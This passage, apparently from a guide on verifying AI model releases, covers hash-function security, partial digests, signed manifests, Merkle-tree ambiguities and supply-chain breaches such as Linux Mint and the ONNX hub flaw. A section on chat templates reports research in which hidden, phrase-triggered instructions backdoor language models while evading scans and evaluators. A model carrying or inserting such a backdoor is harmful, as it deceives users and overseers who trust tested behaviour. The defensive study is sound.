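The expansion formula explains why the difficulty rises so fast. In the 35-step attack, the two blocks differ only in words 4 to 8, 12, 13, 20 and 22 of the expanded 64, and the attacker makes the differences cancel in every other word up to word 34. A difference returns in word 35 because it depends on word 20 (35 − 15 = 20). Since the words are numbered from 0, the two states match after 35 steps. Moving the whole pattern one place later extends the attack to 36 steps, and further moves extend it to 37 and 38. But each move puts more of the pattern after word 15, where the attacker can no longer choose the words and has to rely on chance for the differences to cancel. For 39 steps, that chance is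 too small for the method to beat a generic search.

Published attacks on SHA-256 reach at most 38 of its 64 steps for collisions and 47 for preimages, so they don't support a claim that it is "92% broken", which would require an attack on 59 steps. Some weaker attacks reach further, but they let the attacker choose the starting state, which is fixed when anyone hashes a real file. The percentage would mislead even if the step count were right, because the work does not grow in proportion to the steps. The 45-step preimage attack that Khovratovich, Rechberger and Savelieva published in 2012 covers 70 percent of the steps but saves only about 30 percent of the work of a brute-force search, so it would still take far longer than the age of the universe.

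The 26 steps between 38 and the full 64 are a good reason to trust SHA-256 today, but they do not prove that the full function is secure. Progress has also been uneven. The record number of steps attacked stayed the same for 12 years, then rose by seven in one year. There was some warning before earlier functions were broken. Dobbertin found collisions in the core of MD5, using a starting state he chose, eight years before anyone found one in the full function, and SHA-1 had a theoretical attack for 12 years before anyone carried one out.

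### What AI has added

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, neither of them on a hash function. One was on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST is considering as a standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model's work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. It recovered the key of HAWK-256, a deliberately weak test version, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

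The other attack was on a version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, reduced from ten rounds to seven. The model made a known attack 200 to 800 times faster by removing one guess from it. The improved attack still requires an impractical amount of specially chosen data, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). Anthropic concluded that neither result required changes to any software in use.

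AES is the closer comparison for SHA-256, since both repeat a simple scrambling operation many times. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argues that LLMs won't break this kind of design. The HAWK attack exploited a hidden symmetry in a clean mathematical structure, and hash function designers try to remove all such structure. BLAKE3, for instance, is a long sequence of XORs, additions and rotations, in which XOR destroys the patterns that addition would preserve, and vice versa. Aumasson adds that almost every known attack on these functions is a form of differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have explored for decades and depends partly on slow experiments. Aumasson helped design BLAKE3, and so has expertise and a stake in the question.

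This is a better argument against a sudden break than against steady progress. Zhang and colleagues gained their six steps largely by writing a program to find the kind of difference patterns that earlier researchers had built by hand, and AI agents can write and tune such programs. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* introduces a benchmark of 191 tasks covering hash functions and five other families of cryptographic tools. Among the schemes with no known practical break, each of the five models tested broke 6 to 12 at full strength and 24 to 61 scaled-down variants. Many of those schemes were NIST competition entries that never came into wide use, so they had received much less scrutiny than SHA-256.

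The question became more urgent in December 2026. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

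The joint statement names no algorithm, but the evidence suggests that the weaknesses are not in hash functions. The two companies say the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics" and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not share them. NIST (2026) also remains confident in those standards. One of them, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. A practical way to find second preimages in SHA-256 would therefore threaten a standard that NIST still recommends. The inference is weaker for collisions, because SLH-DSA is designed not to rely on collision resistance.

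*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive systems to remove several cryptographic methods common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that on December 7 the *New York Times* identified elliptic-curve cryptography, the basis of many digital signatures, as an area of concern. If that is right, the laboratory's signature on a digest is more at risk than the digest itself.

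The restrictions could still affect confidence in hash functions. Grubbs, a cryptographer, objects that Anthropic's new safeguards apply to all customers and cover attacks on today's standard algorithms, which include SHA-256. People trust SHA-256 because many researchers have publicly tried and failed to break it. If those researchers cannot use the best available tools, another ten years without a published attack will be weaker evidence of its security than the last ten were.

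### Comparing only part of the digest

A sound hash function gives little protection if the verifier checks only a few digits. PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running models, has an option, off by default, to check a downloaded file against a partial digest in the file's name, such as f37072fd in resnet18-f37072fd.pth. According to the documentation for load_state_dict_from_url, the name should include the "first eight or more digits of the SHA256 hash".

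Eight hexadecimal digits are 32 bits. An attacker who controls the download server can vary a few unimportant bytes at the end of a malicious file and expect to match the eight digits after 2^32 tries, or about 4.3 billion. At 2^30 hashes a second, that takes four seconds. A developer who prepares two files with the same eight digits needs only about 2^16 tries, or 65,000, which takes less than a millisecond.

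Eight hexadecimal digits catch accidental damage, since a randomly damaged file has only a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. They are less reliable as unique names. By the birthday formula, a collection of 77,000 files has an even chance of containing two with the same eight digits.

The next table shows how long the two searches would take at 10^18 hashes a second, a billion times faster than the attacker above.

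| Hexadecimal digits | Bits | Matching a given file | Preparing two files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 4 billionths of a second | Less than a trillionth of a second |
| 16 | 64 | 18 seconds | 4 billionths of a second |
| 32 | 128 | 11 trillion years | 18 seconds |
| 40 | 160 | More than 10^22 years | 14 days |
| 64 | 256 | More than 10^51 years | 11 trillion years |

The first 32 digits of a SHA-256 digest would therefore stop an outsider, but not a dishonest developer with that much computing power. Storing the other 32 digits for all 30 files takes 480 bytes, so there is no good reason to leave them out.

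### Very long files

In the shortcut for long files, an attacker tries to match any of the original's intermediate states. The length field in the padding complicates this because the forged beginning must contain exactly as many blocks as the part it replaces, and the attacker does not know in advance which state the search will match.

Kelsey and Schneier (2005), in *Second Preimages on n-bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work*, solved this with what they call an expandable message. The attacker finds a series of k collisions, each between a single block and a longer run of blocks: 2 blocks in the first collision, 3 in the second, 5 in the third, then 9, and so on. Picking the short or the long version at each stage gives a message of any length from k to k + 2^k − 1 blocks, and every version ends in the same state. From that state, the attacker tries one more block again and again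 until the result equals one of the original's intermediate states. Then they pick the version of the expandable message with the right length and copy the remainder of the original. For a file of 2^k blocks, the total work is about

k × 2^(n/2+1) + 2^(n−k+1).

A 1 TiB file has 2^40 bytes, or 2^34 blocks of 64 bytes. For SHA-256, the first term is about 2^134 and the second is 2^223, so the attack takes about 2^223 hashes instead of 2^256, which is still too many for anyone to compute.

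The same formula gives a smaller safety margin for MD5. The result is about 2^103 hashes for a 4.7 GB file, far fewer than Sasaki and Aoki's attack requires, and 2^95 for a 1 TiB file. A machine that computed MD5 at the 2022 Bitcoin network's hash rate would need about 2,000 years for the smaller file and eight for the larger. No such machine exists, since Bitcoin hardware cannot compute MD5. Even so, an MD5 digest protects a huge dataset archive noticeably less than it protects a small program.

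### Quantum computers

Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, would let a quantum computer find a preimage or second preimage of an n-bit hash in about 2^(n/2) evaluations of the function instead of 2^n, or about 2^128 for SHA-256. These evaluations must run one after another. Splitting the search among a hundred quantum computers would make it only ten times faster, whereas a hundred ordinary computers make an ordinary search a hundred times faster. At a billion evaluations a second, one quantum computer would need about 2^73 years, and finishing within a year would take about 2^146 of them. In *Estimating the Cost of Generic Quantum Pre-image Attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3*, Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues (2016) included the error correction that real machines would need and estimated that an attack on SHA-256 would take about 2^166 basic operations.

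Brassard, Høyer and Tapp described a quantum method in 1997 that finds a collision in an n-bit hash with about 2^(n/3) evaluations, or 2^85 for SHA-256. It also needs a memory of about 2^85 entries that the quantum computer can search. Bernstein argued in 2009 that anyone who could afford that much hardware would find a collision at least as quickly with ordinary processors. Quantum computers are therefore a poor reason to abandon 256-bit digests, though they are a much greater danger to the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that often accompany them.

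### Which function to use

For the laboratory's 30 files, full SHA-256 digests are a sensible default. Almost every operating system includes a tool that computes them, and few hash functions have received as much scrutiny.

SHA-512 has 80 steps and a 512-bit state. The best published collision attack reaches 39 steps and requires 2^178 hashes, and the best preimage attack reaches 51 steps. The variant SHA-512/256 outputs only 256 bits but keeps the 512-bit internal state, which prevents both the long-message attack and the length-extension attack that worked against Flickr.

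SHA-3, which NIST chose in a public competition and standardized in 2015, has a completely different design from SHA-256. It keeps a 1,600-bit state and never outputs all of it. A new attack on SHA-256 would probably not work on SHA-3, so SHA-3 is the natural backup. By 2022, published collision attacks had reached 6 of its 24 rounds.

BLAKE3, released in 2020, splits a file into chunks of 1,024 bytes and combines their hashes in a tree, which lets multiple processor cores work on one large file at once. Its designers kept only 7 of the 10 rounds in its predecessor BLAKE2s because they think older functions do more computation than security requires. They claim 128-bit security for every property, including second-preimage resistance. That is enough in practice, but BLAKE3 is not a NIST standard, so organizations that must follow US government rules may be unable to rely on it.

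A laboratory that expects its digests to matter for decades could publish both a SHA-256 and a SHA3-256 digest of each file. A forger would then have to find two files that collide under both functions, which is at least as hard as finding a collision under the stronger one. It may not be much harder, because Joux showed in 2004 that an attacker can build a huge number of files with the same digest under one block-by-block function with relatively little extra computation, then search among them for a collision under the other. If an old release lists both MD5 and SHA-1 digests, a dishonest publisher would need 64 SHA-1 collisions, which would cost about $700,000 at Leurent and Peyrin's prices, plus about 2^64 MD5 hashes to defeat both checks.

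The hosting site often chooses the hash function. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, stores each model as a repository for Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files. Hugging Face identifies large weight files by their SHA-256 digests, and its newer storage system, Xet, uses BLAKE3 for the pieces it cuts them into. Git still identifies small files and whole versions by SHA-1 in most repositories. Since 2017 it has included a detector, written by Stevens and Shumow, that recognizes the traces known SHA-1 attacks leave in a file. Git also supports SHA-256, and its developers plan to make it the default for new repositories in version 3.0.

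A company that pins its download to a Git version identifier therefore relies on SHA-1 for the file list and the small files, such as the settings and often the vocabulary. If the laboratory is honest, an outsider would need a second preimage to substitute a file, which is still infeasible. If the company does not want to assume the laboratory is honest, it can compute SHA-256 digests of all 30 files and compare them with the evaluator's.

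## Deciding which bytes the digest covers

A digest covers only the bytes fed into the hash function, and a released model includes more than its weights. Suppose 24 of the laboratory's 30 files hold weights. The other six are small, perhaps 20 MB in total, but each can change what the model does.

| File | What it holds | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weight files | The trained numbers, about 5.8 GB per file | Change any behaviour |
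| Weight index | Which weights are in which file | Make the loader read the wrong file |
| Configuration | The number and size of the layers, and other constants | Degrade the model's output |
| Tokenizer | Rules that split text into units and number them | Make the model read one word as another |
| Tokenizer settings | Special units, such as the one that ends a text | Make answers stop early or run on |
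| Chat template | A small program that formats conversations | Add instructions that the user never sees |
| Model code | Python code that some models need to run | Run any command on the company's computer |

If the laboratory published digests for only the weights, all 24 digests could match even if any of the other six files differed. Those six files contain about 0.014 percent of the bytes.

A model may need files that aren't in its folder. A configuration file can refer to code in another repository, which the loader then downloads. An adapter, a small set of weights that modifies a larger model, usually names its base model without including it. The folder's hash covers these references but not the files they point to, so someone could change those files without changing the hash.

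### Changing a model through its chat template

Each time a language model answers, a chat template turns the conversation into a single input text that marks who wrote each message. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered only the template, so that it added hidden instructions whenever a message contained a certain phrase. They tested 18 models from seven families. With the phrase present, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 to 15 percent on average. Without it, they measured no loss, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would probably not have noticed the change.

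In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to make nine models misclassify sentences, with success rates of up to 100 percent. Hugging Face's security scans missed the altered files in both studies. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to find malicious templates, but it caught only a small fraction.

Wang and colleagues altered a template that came with the tokenizer, separate from the weights, so digests of the weight files would still have matched. Fogel and colleagues worked with GGUF, a format that packs the weights, tokenizer and template into one file, so a digest of that file covers the template too. But volunteers make most GGUF files by converting a developer's release, so the developer usually has no digest for them. An attacker can also publish an altered file with a digest that matches it.

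The company could hash the template separately. Converting a model changes the bytes of its weights but doesn't have to change the template, so the company can extract the template from a converted file and compare its digest with the digest of the laboratory's original. A mismatch wouldn't prove an attack, because volunteers sometimes correct formatting errors. But templates are short enough to compare line by line, and Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the template they altered.

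### From a folder to a signed list

To cover all the files, a developer can make a manifest, a list of the files with the digest of each. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common format for signed manifests, which the Open Source Security Foundation developed with several technology companies. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains a library that implements it. If the laboratory signs its release with this library, the software does the following:

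1. It lists every file in the model's folder and subfolders, except any that the settings exclude.
2. It computes a digest of each file, using SHA-256 by default.
3. It pairs each digest with the file's path inside the folder. These 30 pairs are the manifest.
4. It puts the manifest into a standard envelope, hashes the result and signs that digest.
5. It writes the manifest and signature to a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.

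The company's copy of the library first checks the signature. It then hashes the files in the company's folder to build a second manifest and compares it with the signed one, according to Sigstore's *model_signing*. The library can also cut large files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel, which would give this release 150 entries instead of 30. Both sides must divide the files the same way, and the verifier can detect which method the signer used.

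The laboratory could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then mix and match signed files. An attacker could combine the weights from version 2 with the chat template from version 1, and all 30 signatures would be valid. Red Hat also argues against signing the whole model as one block, partly because checking it would require loading it all into memory. That reason is weak, since SHA-256 needs only 64 bytes at a time and Sigstore's library reads 1 MB at a time. A better reason is that with a single digest of the whole model, the company can't tell which file changed or check one file without the others.

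Even with a signed manifest, the verifier must check that every listed file is present under its listed name and that every file present is on the list. In a note on an early version of the format in *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, Maruseac warned that verifiers that only check whether each file's digest appears somewhere in the manifest can miss a deleted file, a renamed file, or two files that have exchanged names. For example, if someone swaps the names of a dataset's training and test files, both digests are still on the list, but anyone who uses the training file will train a model on the test questions.

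### Exceptions to the list

A successful verification covers only the files that the signer included, although Maruseac and colleagues write that it confirms the model as "untampered and authentic". According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the library skips Git files such as .gitignore by default, and the signer can exclude any other file or folder. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has listed the ignored files, and the verifier skips them automatically, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. If the laboratory excluded a folder called "examples" and the model code loaded a file from it, an attacker could replace that file and the check would still pass. The company should read the list of exclusions before it relies on a valid result.

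By default, the check fails if any file is missing or extra. When Red Hat deleted the configuration file from a signed copy of an IBM model, the library reported a mismatch. A mismatch can also occur without tampering. A Git folder may contain short text files in place of the weight files, so IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to make sure first that Git has downloaded the actual weights.

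Version 1.1.0 also added an option to ignore extra files. This is useful if the company keeps its own notes in the model folder, but risky because loaders look for files by name. If Transformers, a widely used library for running models, finds a separate chat template file, it uses that file instead of a template stored in the tokenizer settings. With the option on, an attacker could add such a file and change the model's behaviour without changing any file on the list.

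The rule against extra files also rejects legitimate additions. If the evaluator adds a signed test report to the model folder, the laboratory's signature no longer matches the folder. In December 2025, *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures* (Bean, 2025) proposed leaving signatures and signed reports out of the manifest by default, so that others could add them later. But an attacker could then delete an unfavourable report that was there when the laboratory signed, and the check would still pass. A company that cares about a particular report could refuse any model that comes without it. In April 2026 the developers put the proposal on hold until they had a more general plan for exclusions.

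A symbolic link is a folder entry that points to a file elsewhere. The library stops with an error when it meets one, unless the user allows links, in which case it hashes the file the link points to. The digest is correct when computed, but the file is outside the folder, where another program might change it later. Many users need to allow links anyway, because Hugging Face's download tool normally stores files in one place and links to them from another. The command in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* allows links.

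File names can cause false alarms too. Linux treats Config.json and config.json as two files, while Windows and macOS usually treat them as one. A release that contained both would lose one of them on a Mac, and the check would fail even though nobody had tampered with the release.

### Joining files without losing the boundaries

Someone who wants a single digest for several files might join their contents and hash the result. Suppose a login program has two settings files. The file max_attempts contains 1 and the file timeout contains 20, so a user gets one attempt and has 20 seconds to make it. Joined together, the contents are

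120

An attacker moves the 2 from the start of the second file to the end of the first. This changes max_attempts from 1 to 12 and timeout from 20 to 0, which in this program means no time limit. The joined contents are still 120, so the digest is the same. The hash function received the same input both times, so this isn't a collision. A commitment H(r ‖ m) has the same weakness if the length of r isn't fixed.

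Putting a separator between the files doesn't solve the problem if the separator can also occur inside a file. A model file can contain any sequence of bytes, so no separator is safe. The solution is to write the length of each item before the item itself. With names and lengths included, the two versions become

```
12:max_attempts 1:1  7:timeout 2:20
12:max_attempts 2:12 7:timeout 1:0
```

A program can read either line from left to right and recover the exact names and contents. An encoding is unambiguous if this is always possible, so no two sets of files produce the same string. Two different sets can then share a digest only if someone has found a collision.

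Hashing each file first also fixes the boundaries between files, because every digest has the same length. A small tool on Code Maven computes a 512-bit digest of each file, joins the digests and signs the result. But its description doesn't mention file names. If the joined string contains only digests, renaming a file could go unnoticed as long as the files stayed in the same order.

OMS records each name beside its digest in JSON, a text format that puts names in quotation marks and has rules for quotation marks inside them. The same data can be written in JSON in several ways, with different spacing for example, so a verifier that rebuilt the text might get a different digest. OMS avoids this by including the exact text in the signature file. The envelope around it, called DSSE, also uses lengths. For a manifest of 5,000 bytes, the signed string begins

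DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 5000

followed by the manifest itself. The 28 is the length of the description of the data type that comes after it.

### A Merkle tree over four files

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines digests in pairs until only one is left. Take four files, F1 to F4. First hash each file, then hash the digests two at a time, then hash the two results together:

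```
                 R = H(N1 ‖ N2)
                /              \
     N1 = H(L1 ‖ L2)      N2 = H(L3 ‖ L4)
       /        \            /        \
 L1 = H(F1)  L2 = H(F2)  L3 = H(F3)  L4 = H(F4)
```

L1 to L4 are the leaves, N1 and N2 are inner nodes, and R is the root. Changing one byte of F3 changes L3, which changes N2, which changes R. The root therefore covers all four files.

To check F3 against a trusted R without the other three files, the company needs only L4 and N1, which total 64 bytes. It hashes F3 to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N2, then combines N1 with N2 and compares the result with R.

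For 30 files, a hash tree saves almost nothing, since a plain list of digests takes up only 960 bytes. Trees are more useful when the laboratory divides its files into small pieces so that a downloader can reject a bad piece immediately. The release contains 140,000 pieces of 1 MB, and a list of their digests would take up 4.5 MB. With a tree, the company needs one trusted 32-byte root, plus at most 18 digests (576 bytes) for each piece it checks.

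### One root for two releases

The tree above has a flaw that doesn't depend on any weakness in H. L3 and L4 are 32 bytes each, so joining them gives 64 bytes. A file can contain exactly those 64 bytes.

Suppose the laboratory is dishonest and wants to hide a malicious chat template, F3, and some code, F4. It gives the evaluator a release of three files: the weights F1, the tokenizer F2, and a 64-byte file P that contains L3 ‖ L4. P looks like random data, and the laboratory says it is a seed for a random number generator. With an odd number of files, the evaluator's program moves the last digest up a level unchanged, so it computes

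H(N1 ‖ H(P)) = H(N1 ‖ H(L3 ‖ L4)) = H(N1 ‖ N2) = R.

The evaluator tests the three files and publishes R. The company then receives F1, F2, F3 and F4, builds the tree and also gets R, but the evaluator never saw the template the company is about to use. Both programs hashed the same strings, so nobody has found a collision. One program treated L3 ‖ L4 as a file and the other as a pair of digests.

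RFC 6962, a 2013 standard for public logs of web certificates, prevents this with one extra byte. It puts a byte with value 0 before the data in each leaf, and a byte with value 1 before the two digests in each inner node:

leaf = H(0 ‖ file)

inner node = H(1 ‖ left digest ‖ right digest)

The evaluator's program would now compute H(0 ‖ P) where the company's computes H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4). These inputs begin with different bytes, so the laboratory would need to find a collision to make the digests match. BLAKE3, which also builds a tree, marks its leaves and inner nodes differently for the same reason.

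To see why the extra byte is enough, suppose two lists of files have the same root under RFC 6962. If the two strings hashed to produce that root differ, they are a collision. If they are equal, they begin with the same byte, so both are leaves or both are inner nodes. If both are leaves, the files are identical. If both are inner nodes, their left digests match and so do their right digests, and we can repeat the comparison on each side. We either find a collision or reach the leaves on every branch and find the same files in the same order.

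The argument covers only what the leaves contain. If the leaves contain only the files' contents, someone could rename a file without changing the root, so each leaf should also include the file's name and length.

### Bitcoin's duplicated transactions

Bitcoin uses a Merkle tree to cover the transactions in each block, and the root is part of the data that determines the block's identifier. When a level of the tree has an odd number of digests, Bitcoin copies the last one to make a pair. For three transactions with digests T1, T2 and T3, the root is

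H(H(T1 ‖ T2) ‖ H(T3 ‖ T3)).

A block that lists the third transaction twice has the same root. In 2012 the developer Forrest Voight reported that an attacker could exploit this, and the flaw is listed as CVE-2012-2459 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

An attacker could take a valid new block, repeat some transactions at the end and send the altered copy to other computers on the network. Those computers correctly rejected the copy because it spent the same coins twice, but they also recorded its identifier as permanently invalid. They then rejected the genuine block, which had the same identifier, so an attacker could cut them off from the rest of the network. Bitcoin's developers kept the tree because every existing block depends on it, and changed the software to detect the repeated digests and reject the altered copy without blocking the original.

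RFC 6962 splits the list so that the number of items on the left is the largest power of two smaller than the total, and it never copies a digest. Three files are split into two and one, and the laboratory's 30 into 16 and 14.

Bitcoin's tree doesn't mark leaves either, so a verifier can mistake a 64-byte transaction for an inner node. This flaw, CVE-2017-12842, is harder to exploit than the three-file trick because a transaction has a fixed structure and an attacker must search for digests that fit it. The catalogue puts the cost of an attack at more than a million dollars.

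### Hashing only part of each file

Hashing is usually the slowest part of signing or checking a model, and it takes longer for larger files. At 1 GB a second, the laboratory's release takes 140 seconds, which is a nuisance for a program that loads models often, so a developer might be tempted to hash only a sample of the bytes.

A tool that reads 64 KB from the same position in each of the 30 files reads about 2 MB, or 0.0014 percent of the release. An attacker who knows the position can change everything else without changing the digest. The digest also does not reliably identify the model, because two models can share it by accident. Developers often adapt an existing model by training only some of its layers. If the sampled bytes belong to the other layers, the original and the adapted model have the same digest.

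Checking a random sample reliably detects only changes that affect many pieces. Suppose the company receives its copy first, then picks 1,000 of the 140,000 one-megabyte pieces at random and checks each against a trusted Merkle root. If an attacker has altered 1 percent of the pieces, the company has about a 99.996 percent chance of noticing. But an attacker can alter about 500,000 weights by changing a single piece, and the company then has only a 0.7 percent chance of catching it.

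## Establishing where the reference digest came from

A company that hashes every byte of all 30 files still needs a list of digests to compare them with. An attacker who can replace both the files and the list can hash their own files and publish those digests, without needing a collision or a second preimage. Attackers have done this to at least one popular operating system, and a widely used library for AI models had the same weakness until 2026.

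### The Linux Mint breach

On February 20, 2016, attackers broke into the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, through its WordPress software. Linux Mint told its users that night that the attackers had changed the links on the download page to point to their own copy of one edition, which contained a backdoor and was hosted on a server in Bulgaria. Hundreds of people downloaded it, according to *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in CNCF's catalogue of attacks on software suppliers. A reader's comment under gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised*, citing the news site ZDNet, adds that the attackers also changed the MD5 digests on the site to match their copy. Anyone who checked the download against those digests would have found a match.

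Other servers still had the genuine digests. Clement Lefebvre, who led the project, said the team learned of the attack quickly because people found conflicting digests. One user in New Zealand downloaded two copies, got the same wrong digest for both, and didn't install either. Another user had already spent hours installing the doctored version without checking it.

Several users asked why the site didn't use HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic and stops anyone from altering it on the way. Lefebvre replied that HTTPS would have made no difference, because the hacked server would have sent the same false information over the encrypted connection. Another user asked how anyone could trust the digests in the notice, since the notice was also on the project's website. Lefebvre referred them to a signed list on a mirror site.

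Lee, in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, pointed out that SHA-256 digests on the same page would have failed in the same way. Lee also wrote that making a backdoored copy with the genuine file's MD5 digest would not be difficult, but this is wrong because the attackers would have needed a second preimage. Lee recommended digital signatures. Linux Mint already signed its lists of SHA-256 digests, but the download page didn't mention the signatures or explain how to check them.

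### A model loader that trusted the attacker's list

ONNX is an open format for exchanging AI models. Its Python library had a function, onnx.hub.load(), that downloaded a model from a GitHub repository and checked its SHA-256 digest. According to GitHub's security advisory *GHSA-HQMJ-H5C6-369M* (March 2026), the function took the expected digest from a manifest in the same repository as the model, so "the hash will always match" if an attacker owns the repository.

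For unofficial repositories, the function normally printed a warning and asked the user to confirm, but a setting called silent turned this off. NVD's *CVE-2026-28500*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists ONNX versions up to 1.20.1 as affected. It describes the missing warning but not the digest check, so a developer who read only that entry might have restored the warning without changing the check. Corgea, a security company, reports that the ONNX developers removed the whole feature.

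### What each remedy adds

The company can protect its reference digests in several ways, and each depends on different people.

| Remedy | What it adds | Whom the company has to trust | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest from a second source | The attacker has to change two places | Whoever runs the second source | Both sources copy the same hacked page |
| HMAC | Only holders of a secret key can make a valid code | Everyone who has the key | One of them forges a code |
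| Signature with a known key | Only the laboratory can sign | The laboratory and the source of its public key | Someone steals the private key |
| Sigstore signature | No long-lived private key to steal | The laboratory's login provider and Sigstore | Someone takes over the account, or the verifier accepts the wrong account |
| Entry in a transparency log | Every signing becomes public | The log's operator and the people who watch it | Nobody watches |
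| Trusted timestamp | Proof that a signature existed by a certain time | The timestamp service | An old version has a valid timestamp too |

### A second source

The evaluator is the company's best second source for the digests. It hashed the files it tested, so if the company's digests match those in the evaluator's report, the company has the tested files, even if someone has since changed the laboratory's page. To pass off different files, the attacker would have to alter the report as well.

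A second source for the digests helps only if it doesn't copy the first. Many mirror sites update from the original every night and would copy an attacker's digests too. An old copy of the digest list can therefore be more useful than a fresh one. The Linux Mint attack lasted about a day, so a list saved the week before would have exposed it. But someone has to compare the two lists, and most people who download a file check one page at most.

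### A shared key

HMAC can protect the company's own storage, though it is a poor choice for public releases. After checking the model once, the company computes an HMAC of the manifest with a secret key and stores the result beside the files. An intruder who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key could still change the model and the manifest, but couldn't compute a matching HMAC.

But every server that checks the code needs the key. If 200 servers load the model, an intruder on any one of them can alter the model, compute a valid code for it, and pass both to the other 199, much like the forgery in Dhekne's tests. With a signature, the servers would need only the public key.

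### A signature and the key behind it

A trusted digest covers one release, while a trusted public key covers everything the laboratory signs with the matching private key. The company can get the public key once, store it, and use it to check each new version. An attacker who later takes over the hosting site can replace the files and the manifest but can't sign the new manifest.

The company still has to get the right public key. A user who suggested signatures in a comment under Linux Mint's notice warned that an attacker could replace the link to the project's key with a link to their own. The user proposed that well-known community members sign the project's key so that newcomers could recognize it. A certificate authority does the same job commercially by checking who controls a key and signing a certificate to confirm it.

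NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from its model catalogue's server and give it to the verification program. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who then downloaded all three would see "Verification succeeded", while one who used a certificate saved before the replacement would see an error.

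If someone steals the private key, their signatures will pass the same check as the laboratory's. The laboratory can announce that the key is no longer good, but the company has to hear about it and then decide whether to trust older releases. The ones signed before the theft are fine, but the thief can sign a new file and backdate it.

### Signing with an account

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys by tying each signature to an account. To sign the manifest, the laboratory's software creates a new pair of keys, and an employee or an automated system logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider issues a token that names the account. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate for the new public key. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key, and Sigstore records the signature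 and certificate in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the company can verify the signature years later because the log shows that the laboratory signed while the certificate was valid.

To verify a signature, the company has to specify which account should have made it. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to require the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and a particular login provider. Anyone with an account can get a Sigstore certificate, so an attacker could sign a doctored copy of Granite with their own account, and a verifier that accepted any valid signature would accept the copy.

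The company also has to find out which account is correct. If it reads the address on the model's download page, whoever controls that page can replace the address, just as the Linux Mint attackers could replace the digest. But an address is easier to protect than a digest because it rarely changes, the laboratory can write it into a contract, and a person can remember it.

Someone who takes over the account can sign as the laboratory until the laboratory notices. Automated systems have accounts too, and anyone who can run code inside such a system may be able to sign. Model hubs are also starting to sign on behalf of their users. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the OMS format, describes a prototype for Google's hub Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload. This saves developers work, but it would also sign files uploaded by someone who had stolen a developer's password. The signature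 shows which account uploaded the files, but the laboratory may not have trained them.

### A log that someone has to read

An insider with access to the right account can sign a model as the company, but can't keep the signature secret, because the company's verifier requires proof that the signature is in the log. Sigstore's announcement goes further, saying that the log helps with monitoring so that a rogue insider cannot release models as if the company had signed them.

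The laboratory therefore has to search the log for its own name and compare the entries with its list of releases. An entry contains a digest and an identity, but no model, so an outsider who sees a new entry can't tell whether the laboratory meant to make it. If the laboratory signs 40 test versions a day, an extra entry will be easy to miss. Until somebody notices it, every verifier will accept the insider's model. Monitoring also works only if the log's operator doesn't delete or hide entries, which has to be proved separately.

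### A trusted timestamp

A timestamp service receives a digest, adds the current time and signs the two together. It does not receive the file, so a laboratory can timestamp an unreleased model without revealing it. The usual standard, RFC 3161, dates from 2001.

Timestamps help after someone steals a signing key. If the theft took place on June 10, the company can keep accepting signatures with an earlier timestamp and reject the rest. The thief can sign any file, but can't get a timestamp from May unless the timestamp service cooperates or has lost its own key. The laboratory may know only when it discovered the theft, so it should pick a cutoff date early enough to be confident that the theft happened later.

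The December 2026 reports about weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography make this more important, because Sigstore uses elliptic-curve signatures by default. If attackers learned to forge these signatures, a new one would be weak evidence, but one that a trusted party had provably recorded before forgery was possible would still be good evidence. Many timestamp services use the same kinds of signature, so a record that doesn't depend on one, such as a printed digest or a copy held by the evaluator, would be safer. HMAC would not be affected, because it doesn't use elliptic curves.

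### Old versions with valid signatures

None of these remedies stops the replay attack that Dhekne tested, also called a rollback. After the laboratory replaces a defective version 1 with version 2, an attacker who controls the hosting site can still serve version 1 with its original manifest, signature, log entry and timestamp, all valid.

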